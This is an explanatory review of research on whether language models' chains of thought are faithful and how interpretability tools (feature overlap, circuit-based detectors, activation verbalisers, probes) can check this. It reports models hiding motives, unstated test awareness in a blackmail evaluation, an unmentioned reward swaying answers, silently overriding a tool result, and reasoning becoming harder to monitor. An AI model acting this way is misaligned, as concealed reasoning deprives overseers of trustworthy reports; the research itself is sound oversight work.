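Wang and colleagues also looked at what the shared features represented. One LogiQA question concerned the decline of Chinese folk art, and Gemma-2-9B chose the right option, that folk culture needs protection. Some features matched words in its chain of thought. Others responded to Chinese names in Roman letters or to exam questions translated from Chinese into English, neither of which was mentioned there. Wang and colleagues conclude from cases like this that causally important concepts don't always appear in the chain of thought.

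The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for any single unwritten concept is weak, because Δp measures the effect of removing all the shared features at a layer together rather than each one separately. A chain of thought that doesn't mention that the model recognised an exam question is incomplete, but the omission doesn't make it false.

### Should a faithful chain resemble a direct answer?

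Δp measures faithfulness only if a faithful chain of thought should use the same concepts as an answer given without one, which is doubtful. A model might estimate the product in a long multiplication when it has to answer at once, but multiply digit by digit when it can write out the steps. Those steps could be perfectly faithful and still have little in common with the estimate.

The measure also ranks the imaginary machines in the wrong order. Machine B would get the highest possible score because its answer comes from the same stored number with or without the printed steps. The overlap is therefore complete, and removing the shared part would destroy the answer. Machine A, which does work from its printed steps, has no direct answer to compare them with.

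Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which the answers with and without written reasoning agreed, so that gains in accuracy from writing would not confuse the comparison. This excluded the questions on which writing changed the answer, where the text most clearly influenced the model.

Their results fit this worry. Average Δp was highest on ARC-Easy, at 0.37 to 0.92 depending on the model, and lowest on GSM8K's maths problems, at 0.04 to 0.17. Yet Lanham and colleagues had found that on ARC-Easy their model almost always gave the same answer wherever they cut its reasoning. Δp also depends on confidence, because it can't exceed the probability the model initially assigned to its direct answer. A model that is unsure without written reasoning therefore can't have a high Δp.

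Wang and colleagues say that they measure the reuse of features and do not settle what faithfulness is. In a small comparison, Δp had a correlation of 0.25 with the unlearning test and about 0.10 with text-editing tests. Their results show that when a model reaches the same answer with and without written reasoning, it still uses many of the concepts behind the direct answer after writing its reasoning. But because they read the activations only where the model answers, they can't tell whether those concepts came from the question or from the written reasoning.

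### A detector that learned from readers

Other researchers have trained detectors to classify individual chains. The simplest kind is a probe, which computes a score from a list of activations h:

p = σ(w · h + b).

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training determines w and b from labelled examples. Wang and colleagues report that Occhipinti and colleagues trained a probe in 2026 to separate faithful from unfaithful reasoning chains. A probe learns whatever its labels measure, as Jia and Mu found with their own probe.

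Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built a more elaborate detector on top of circuit tracing. It works in five steps:

1. In each sentence of the chain, pick a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
2. Trace the circuits behind those tokens, and use a small network to summarise each sentence's circuit as a list of numbers.
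3. Make a second list for each sentence by averaging the model's activations over its tokens at one layer.
4. Link the sentences into two graphs, one for each kind of list, and measure the distance between the graphs.
5. Call the chain unfaithful if the distance is above a threshold.

The detector compares two measures of the model's internal activity, and neither is what a reader would take the sentence to mean. The paper describes this as comparing the model's internal computation with the reasoning it displays, but the averaged activations also come from inside the model.

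Nor is there any independent reason to think that a short distance means a faithful chain. For a chain with distance s, training minimises

(1 − y) × s + y × max(0, M − s),

where y is 1 if people labelled the chain unfaithful and 0 otherwise, and M is a target distance. Training therefore pulls the two graphs together for chains that people called faithful and pushes them apart for the others.

The labels come from FaithCoT-Bench, whose annotators judged only the text. So although the detector uses information from inside the model, it learns to predict people's judgements of the text.

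On chains from Llama-3.1-8B, it did better than the alternatives:

| Accuracy on | Circuit-based detector | Judge model | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | 52.9% | 57.5% |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0% | 61.1% | 51.1% |
| Algebra | 77.0% | 73.7% | 71.6% |
| Biology | 78.0% | 70.2% | 46.4% |

Another table in the paper swaps the detector's algebra and biology figures, which makes little difference here. Accuracy can overstate how good a detector is when most chains have the same label. Shen and colleagues report that annotators for the original benchmark labelled 22% of this model's algebra chains unfaithful. On a sample with that mix, a detector that called every chain faithful would be right 78% of the time. The circuit-based detector has clearly learned more than that, because its F1 scores, which penalise missed unfaithful chains, were between 61% and 80%, far higher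 than a detector that never flagged anything would score.

So the model's activity contains signs of whatever the annotators were responding to, but those signs may differ between subjects. When the researchers trained the detector on one set and tested it on another, it transferred well between some pairs, but most transfers to or from algebra kept less than half of the usual F1 score. A detector that recognised unfaithfulness in general should lose less.

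### Translating activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that needs no labels of this kind. Its two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes one list of activations from a single token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor estimates the original list from those paragraphs alone.

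If h is the original list and ĥ the rebuilt one, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the share of the variation that survives the round trip:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average list. The share is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average and 1 if it rebuilds every list perfectly. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

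The training rewards text that lets the reconstructor recover the numbers, but does not directly reward true text. The two parts could in principle have developed a private code. To make readable text more likely, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model. When they later reworded the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

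One case resembles machine B. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used that number. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they influenced the final answer more strongly than the tool's result did.

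### Knowing about a test without saying so

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined, and it never mentioned in its written reasoning that this might be a test. But the verbaliser's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

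To see how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the verbaliser describe the activations at each one. A judge model marked a response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two authors graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%.

In a comparison set of 50 ordinary coding sessions, the same procedure marked two (4%), both of them conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

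Fifty sessions are too few to estimate the background rate precisely. Two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% may be no different from ordinary use. Small errors also add up over the 50 descriptions checked per response. If one description in a thousand wrongly indicated test awareness, and the errors were independent, about 5% of responses would count as test-aware by mistake.

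Nobody can observe directly whether a model thinks it is in a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure moved when it should. Besides comparing evaluations with real use, they tried two changes:

- **Steering.** They took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said it was in a test and on a matched prompt that did not. Adding this difference while the model worked raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
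- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations, for instance by turning an exam question in chemistry into a message from someone in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the changes were small enough to be chance.

Together, these checks make it likely that the verbaliser detects something about being in a test that the model doesn't write down. They don't show how strongly the model believes it is being tested. Some descriptions counted as test-aware merely for naming a familiar benchmark, and a model could recognise where a question comes from without thinking about being observed.

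The checks also don't show whether the awareness affected what the model did. Another experiment comes closer to showing this. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt stating that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbaliser's text did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This links a consideration the model left unwritten to its answer. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

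### The verbaliser's own mistakes

The verbaliser also produces false claims about its input. For a passage on Korean historical records, its output included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such errors at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce it. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was not reliable enough to check individual claims.

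These error rates cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. The interesting claims are about the model's thinking, and no one can look up whether those are true. The verbaliser is itself a language model and may infer things that the activations don't contain, so its output, like a chain of thought, may be convincing without being faithful.

The verbaliser also misses things. On the blackmail test, the model wrote down a suspicion that it was being tested more often than the verbaliser detected one. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long response explains part of this, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written statement did not mention a test. Not detecting the suspicion is therefore weak evidence that the model did not have it.

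### A model with a known secret

Researchers can check these tools more directly on a model they have trained to hide something. Developers used invented documents to teach one such model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, that the systems used to score AI answers share 52 odd preferences, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to satisfy most of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so, which deliberately made its own account of its motives unreliable.

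Lindsey and colleagues found features for these preferences that were active in all 100 short conversations they tried. When a user asked for a list of top law schools, the model usually followed the list with irrelevant advice, telling the user to report crimes to the emergency services in 42% of runs and to vote in 56%. After the researchers suppressed the features, these figures fell to 6% and 0%. The graph suggested that the model put chocolate in recipes mostly out of a separate habit, with only a weak contribution from the same features. Judging from behaviour alone, the hidden aim could explain the advice and the chocolate equally well, but it contributed much more to the advice.

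Lindsey and colleagues knew the cause of the model's odd behaviour before they started. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model to an AI agent that did not know the cause and asked it to find it. Agents that could use the verbaliser succeeded without seeing any of the training data, but agents with a sparse autoencoder did not do so reliably. The result depended on which layer the verbaliser read, since one trained on a later layer named individual preferences but not the idea behind them.

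The verbaliser had also started as a copy of the model it was describing, so its weights already held what the invented documents had taught. When it named the scoring systems' preferences, it may have been reading them from the activations or recalling them from its own weights. Either would be enough for an auditor who wants to uncover a secret, but only reading them from the activations would be evidence of what the model computed on a particular question.

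## Is interpretability evidence stronger, and by how much?

Tools that read a model's activations make mistakes, but they can answer some questions that behavioural tests cannot. For example, no input text can distinguish machine C from the version of machine A with a fallback. But only C has already stored 95 when it starts to write, so a tester who can look inside needs only to check for that number.

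### What a good or a poor instrument is worth

The value of that check depends on how often it goes wrong. Suppose a tester thinks C and A are equally likely, and has a probe trained to detect a stored answer. If the probe reports one, Bayes' rule gives

P(C | report) = P(report | C) / [P(report | C) + P(report | A)].

The equal starting probabilities cancel out. The table applies the formula to three results, with invented error rates.

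| Result | How often C gives it | How often A gives it | Probability of C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine prints 95 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| A good probe reports a stored 95 | 80% | 10% | 0.89 |
| A poor probe reports a stored 95 | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |

Seeing the machine print 95 leaves the tester's probability that it is machine A at 0.5, because both machines always print 95. A report from the good probe lowers that probability to about 0.11, and a report from the poor probe lowers it to 0.4.

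Repetition can make up for a poor probe if its mistakes are independent from run to run. When the machine really is C, each run with the good probe raises the logarithm of the odds by an average of

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36,

where the second term covers the runs in which the probe misses the stored number. For the poor probe the average is 0.08. Odds of 20 to 1 require a rise of ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the tester can expect to need about 3 runs with the good probe and 37 with the poor one. But if something in the question misleads the probe every time, more runs on that question won't help.

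Behavioural tests sometimes give stronger evidence than interpretability. Suppose a model is either A, which uses its printed steps, or B, which ignores them. If a digit in the steps is changed, A's answer follows the change 95% of the time and B's only 5% of the time. Seeing the answer follow one such edit raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.95, a larger increase than the good probe gave for C.

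Another possible explanation can weaken the evidence from even a good probe. A machine D might work from its printed steps, as A does, but also compute 95 at the start and never use it. The good probe would detect a stored number in 80% of runs on D, as on C. After a positive result, a tester who initially gave A, C and D a probability of one third each would give A 0.06 and the other two 0.47 each.

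The tester has to intervene to tell C from D, because the probe can show only that the number is there, not whether the machine uses it. If the tester replaces the stored 95 with 85 before the machine writes anything, C will write steps that lead to 85, while D will still add the digits and print 95.

### How researchers rank the evidence

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a recent textbook, makes the same distinction. It sorts evidence for claims about machine cognition into three levels, and illustrates them with a story in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away.

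- **Behavioural:** where does the model say Maxi will look?
- **Representational:** can a probe find in the activations where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is?
- **Mechanistic:** if a researcher changes that stored belief, does the model's answer change to match?

Van Duijn and colleagues consider mechanistic evidence the strongest, because a model might answer correctly by having memorised the test, and might never use information that a probe can find. One of their examples includes behavioural, probing and mechanistic evidence. Researchers trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It learned to do so, and a probe could recover the position of the pieces from its activations, although nobody had shown the model a board. When the researchers edited the board position represented in those activations, the model predicted moves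 that were legal in the edited position but not in the real one.

*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence for claims that models deceive people, scheme or try to preserve themselves. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does, functional evidence shows how that behaviour affects people or other systems, and causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the model does it. The paper describes these levels as "claim-relative, not hierarchical". For example, a study can establish a narrow cause without showing any harm, and behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring a model more closely.

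Causal-mechanistic evidence in this sense can come from outside the model. Gupta and colleagues require an intervention and a test of other explanations, but the cause can be a prompt or a training signal as well as an internal mechanism. A careful hint test, repeated with and without the hint, could therefore provide causal-mechanistic evidence that the hint changed the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues list Turpin and colleagues' hint tests under mechanistic evidence about self-knowledge. So when someone claims that mechanistic evidence is stronger, it helps to check whether they mean evidence from inside the model or from any controlled intervention. Much of the advantage comes from intervening, which testers can also do by editing text.

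In their November 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez and colleagues count only interventions on the model's internals as mechanistic analysis. They conclude that it supports the strongest claims but is resource-intensive, is often incomplete and doesn't guarantee reliable control. They recommend it when a guarantee has to hold for inputs outside the test set, or when a developer has to show that a model lacks some ability, because behavioural tests can only show that an ability is present. For routine screening they prefer behavioural tests, which are fast and need few resources.

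### Can the activations change while the answer stays the same?

Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural evaluation can't identify the mechanism behind a test score. They cite one study for this, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026), which Barez co-wrote. The study tested vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about images, then repeated the questions after shifting, rotating or cropping the images, or writing text on them.

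Wani and colleagues' main results come from a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Shifting the image changed the answer in 6.2% of trials, and writing misleading text on it, such as "Answer is X", changed the answer in 19.2%. They also measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations for the original and altered images just before it answered. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction. When the model had to answer in its own words, the similarity was about 0.99 after a shift and 0.866 after misleading text. In some cases the activations moved almost as far as they would for an unrelated image, but the answer stayed the same.

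This study shows that a model's activations can change while its answer stays the same. It is weaker evidence that the model switched methods, because writing words across the picture should change the activations anyway. A model that read the words and correctly ignored them would show the same pattern. The study also doesn't test stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues' general claim is still right, but the identifiability argument and networks that researchers have built to behave identically support it better.

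### What a finite experiment can prove

He and colleagues, who built one such pair, also worked out how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. Their theory extends the calculation for the two probes to cases with many possible mechanisms. A claim might be that at most three components carry a certain piece of information. He and colleagues look for the mechanism that would make this claim false but produce the most similar data. They write D* for the average evidence per trial that separates the true mechanism from that rival, when the experimenter divides the trials between measurements in the best way. They then prove two results:

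- If D* is zero, no experiment of that kind can establish the claim, however long it runs. Any rule that keeps its error rate below α will assert the claim with probability at most α.
- If D* is above zero, a rule that is sure to assert the claim needs at least ln(1/α) / D* trials on average.

With α at 5%, ln(1/α) is again about 3.0. If C and A were the only possibilities, D* would be 1.36 for the good probe and 0.08 for the poor one.

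For the pair with identical behaviour, D* is zero for the behavioural trials. Recording from one unit inside the network, with a 10% error rate, gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording from all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

Recording only part of a network's internals can leave a question as open as behavioural tests do. In a four-unit network, He and colleagues tried to measure integrated information, which some theorists connect with consciousness. When one unit was left unrecorded, the data were consistent with any value from 0 to 1.13 bits, where the maximum for such a network is 1.21. More data could not narrow the range. In a network with two hidden units, directly setting one of them distinguished between mechanisms that recordings alone could not tell apart.

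He and colleagues then applied the method to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They studied attention heads, the parallel parts of each attention step. They ran a model on two prompts with different answers, copied the output of a few heads from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Before each experiment, they stated how many heads they thought would be enough and how many trials they would need to confirm it. They confirmed 220 of 223 of these claims. The number of trials ranged from 32 to about 45,000 and fell within the predicted range for 89% of the confirmed claims.

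Some of these models behaved alike but had different circuits. Three models from one family named the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads to carry the answer, while the smaller and larger models each needed three.

A simpler way to test such a claim is to measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if the rate is above the threshold. He and colleagues tried this on six versions of GPT-2, a small, old model, using false claims for which the true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold. The simple method accepted 38% of these claims with 100 prompts and still accepted 16% with 2,000. Their own method accepted none in 3,600 attempts. The evidence for a published circuit can therefore look stronger than it is, even when the researchers made no mistakes in their interventions.

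The work required also depends on the kind of claim. A researcher can show that a small set of heads is enough by finding one such set, but showing that no smaller set is enough means ruling out every smaller set. Testing all the single heads in a model took roughly a thousand interventions, and testing all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

Claims about stated reasoning differ in the same way. One example is enough to show that a model used something it didn't mention, such as the reward that Claude Opus 4.6 left out when it chose an even number, but showing that the text leaves out nothing that mattered requires a search through everything the model might have used. Interpretability should therefore be much better at showing that an account is incomplete than that it is complete. Verifying that a model lacks an ability, as Barez and colleagues hope to do, should be difficult for the same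 reason.

These guarantees cover chance errors in the experiment, not a researcher's interpretation of the result. An experiment can show that two attention heads are enough to change an answer, but researchers need further evidence to say what those heads represent.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

Critics of probes point out that finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) supports this criticism. Across 32 open models, how well a probe could extract English grammatical structure from a model's activations didn't predict how well the model did on grammar tests.

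A probe may also detect something other than the property it is named for. Gupta and colleagues tested two existing deception probes on honest text, such as obvious sarcasm or a translation of someone else's lie, and the probes often labelled it deceptive. If a probe reacts to falsehood or a villainous tone, its output is weak evidence of whether the model is trying to mislead anyone.

Researchers usually respond by intervening on the model's activations. For example, researchers had reported that whether a model refuses a harmful request depends on a single direction in its activations. He et al. tested this on five models that refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests. Removing the direction reduced this to at most 1.4% in every model, while adding a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. A direction that the models didn't use seems unlikely to have such large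 and specific effects in both cases.

Failed interventions are harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues note that the best direction for predicting a behaviour often differs from the best one for changing it, so a probe can help detect the behaviour even if steering along the probe's direction has no effect. Barez and colleagues mention the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables one. A model could therefore give the same answer without a component it normally uses. Deleting a written reasoning step has the same problem if the model can work the step out again.

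Interventions can also help study stated reasoning directly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models that learned simple preferences through training on decisions, but were not trained to describe those preferences. Some could still report them accurately. The researchers disabled layers and estimated the effect of swapping activations to find where each model held its preferences and where it produced its reports. In the models that reported accurately, the two locations were the same.

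The method tests whether a report and a decision have a common cause, without checking whether the report is true. Having a common cause is close to what faithfulness requires. Machine B would fail the test because its printed steps and stated method play no part in producing 95. But so far the method can only distinguish a group of accurate models from a group of inaccurate ones, not classify an individual model. The researchers also used small add-ons to one family of models, and preferences with a simple linear form. We don't yet know whether the method would work on a long chain of thought.

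### Partial and competing explanations

Internal explanations are usually partial. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one particular token, so explaining a behaviour that unfolds over hundreds of tokens would require combining many circuits. Even then, the researcher may have found only one of several mechanisms that contribute to the result.

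Some claims need a more complete circuit than others. The circuit for 36 + 59 could be incomplete and still show that Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the size of the answer, a step its explanation left out. Showing that the model never carried a 1 would have required a circuit with nothing important missing.

A more serious problem is that several circuits may explain the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that different internal mechanisms can map the same inputs to the same outputs. Suppose a network has two complete routes to an answer. One researcher isolates the first route, finds that it gives the right answers by itself, and calls it the mechanism. Another does the same with the second. Both circuits work, but neither researcher has shown that the network relies on theirs alone.

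In this case researchers can make progress by changing both routes, separately and together, while the whole network runs. They can also state the claim more precisely. In five of the GPT-2 models, He and colleagues checked every pair of the 144 attention heads and found exactly one pair that carried the answer in at least 90% of cases. That pair is unique only for this way of dividing up the model and this threshold. At a 95% threshold, some of the models needed three heads.

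Méloux and colleagues also discuss what Gupta and colleagues call "dead-salmon" artefacts, in which interpretability methods produce convincing explanations even for random networks, which have learned nothing. The name comes from a brain-scanning study that seemed to find activity in a dead fish. If a method found a convincing explanation in 80% of trained networks and 70% of random ones, a success would raise the probability that there was a real mechanism only from 0.5 to 0.53. If it succeeded on 5% of random networks, the same success would raise the probability to 0.94. Researchers need to run the method on random networks as a control, because they can't estimate these rates from a single explanation that looks sensible.

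### Tools that depend on behaviour

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods which match internal patterns to everyday psychological terms are too fragile to give the results people need. It recommends grounding interpretability in demanding behavioural tests across many realistic situations. Researchers already validate many of their tools on behaviour. For example, they train lie-detection probes on statements they know to be false, and they judge an intervention by whether it changes the output.

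Despite this dependence, internal evidence can add to behavioural evidence. A doctor may learn to read scans by comparing them with symptoms, and then use a scan to find a disease before symptoms appear. The scan is informative if it means the same thing in a patient without symptoms. Using an interpretability tool this way similarly assumes that a tool validated on planted lies or known answers also works on a model's ordinary reasoning. That assumption needs its own evidence, and researchers can get some by building models whose internal workings they know, as He and colleagues did with small networks.

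*Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) suggests using behavioural tests to find a pattern worth studying and mechanistic interpretability to find out how the model produces it. This approach makes sense for hint tests. If a hint repeatedly changes the answer and the chain of thought never mentions it, researchers know where to look and what an internal explanation has to account for.

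Looking inside a model sometimes adds nothing to reading the text. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and runs experiments to explain it. Each experiment changes part of the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. They then showed AI agents the original transcript and a claim about what a particular change would do, and asked the agents whether the claim was true.

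Some agents also had a tool that read the model's activations. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the study, lists a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder among these tools. The second is the type used to describe Claude Opus 4.6's activations in words. No agent with a tool did better than one that had only read the transcript.

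The tools were of little use for the question in this case. The activations may have contained useful information that the tools didn't extract or the agents didn't know how to use. The questions were also about behaviour, for which a transcript is already a good guide. Karvonen and colleagues could score the agents only because an experiment on the prompt had supplied the answers. No such experiment could supply an answer for C and the version of A with a fallback, so the result doesn't show how useful the tools would be there. Still, it is a good reason to compare an internal tool with simply reading the text before adopting the tool.

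Even an accurate tool can mislead if researchers choose their cases badly. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) warns that a probe's results can be invalid when the behaviour under study determines which cases the researchers include. For example, if they study how early a model settles on its answer but keep only questions it can answer immediately, the probe will probably find an early answer in most of them because of that selection. The paper points out that nothing in the probe's results would reveal the mistake.

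Interpretability tools improve, so it matters which version the researchers used for a given result. For example, Anthropic's Jacobian lens lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It averages measurements from many positions in a text, and some positions add noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that mostly discards the noisy measurements and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

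### How far developers rely on these tools

Lindsey (December 2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, over the past year, Anthropic's interpretability team has given more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team previously concentrated on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey says that safety work increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour and to catch it during training and use. Lindsey also considers it increasingly urgent to improve and evaluate tools that monitor activations, which suggests that these tools still need work.

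Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where it could measure progress. Two of the best-equipped teams have thus decided that they can do more good with partial explanations, so a complete account of a leading model's reasoning is probably not coming soon, though neither change shows that one is impossible.

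One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that behavioural evidence may be getting weaker. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model's text reveals less, an internal tool can become more valuable by comparison without becoming more accurate. In the worked example, the poor probe was still more informative than a printout that was equally likely under both hypotheses.

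### Who can collect the evidence

The best evidence is of little use to someone who has no way of collecting it. The table shows what each kind usually requires.

| Evidence | What the tester needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with and without a hint | Ordinary use of the model | Anyone |
| What the chain of thought mentions | The original text of the chain | The developer, and anyone running an open model |
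| Answers after an edit to the chain | A way to make the model continue from edited text | The developer, and anyone running an open model |
| What the activations contain | A way to record activations | The developer, and anyone running an open model |
| What the model uses internally | A way to change activations or weights | The developer, and anyone running an open model |

Some commercial services offer more than ordinary use, but few give access to activations. Van Duijn and colleagues give this as one reason why most mechanistic studies cover small models and narrow tasks. The exceptions are developers' studies of their own models, but van Duijn and colleagues point out that other researchers can't easily replicate these. Internal analysis also requires computing power, specialised staff and time, which is a further barrier.

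Outside researchers can often repeat a developer's method on an open model. If it works there, that is evidence for the method, but not for a particular claim about the commercial model. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that works on one model may fail on another. They also note that when a developer updates a model after release, earlier evaluations describe a version that is no longer running, and the mechanism behind a behaviour can change without changing test scores. Internal findings may therefore need to be checked again after an update.
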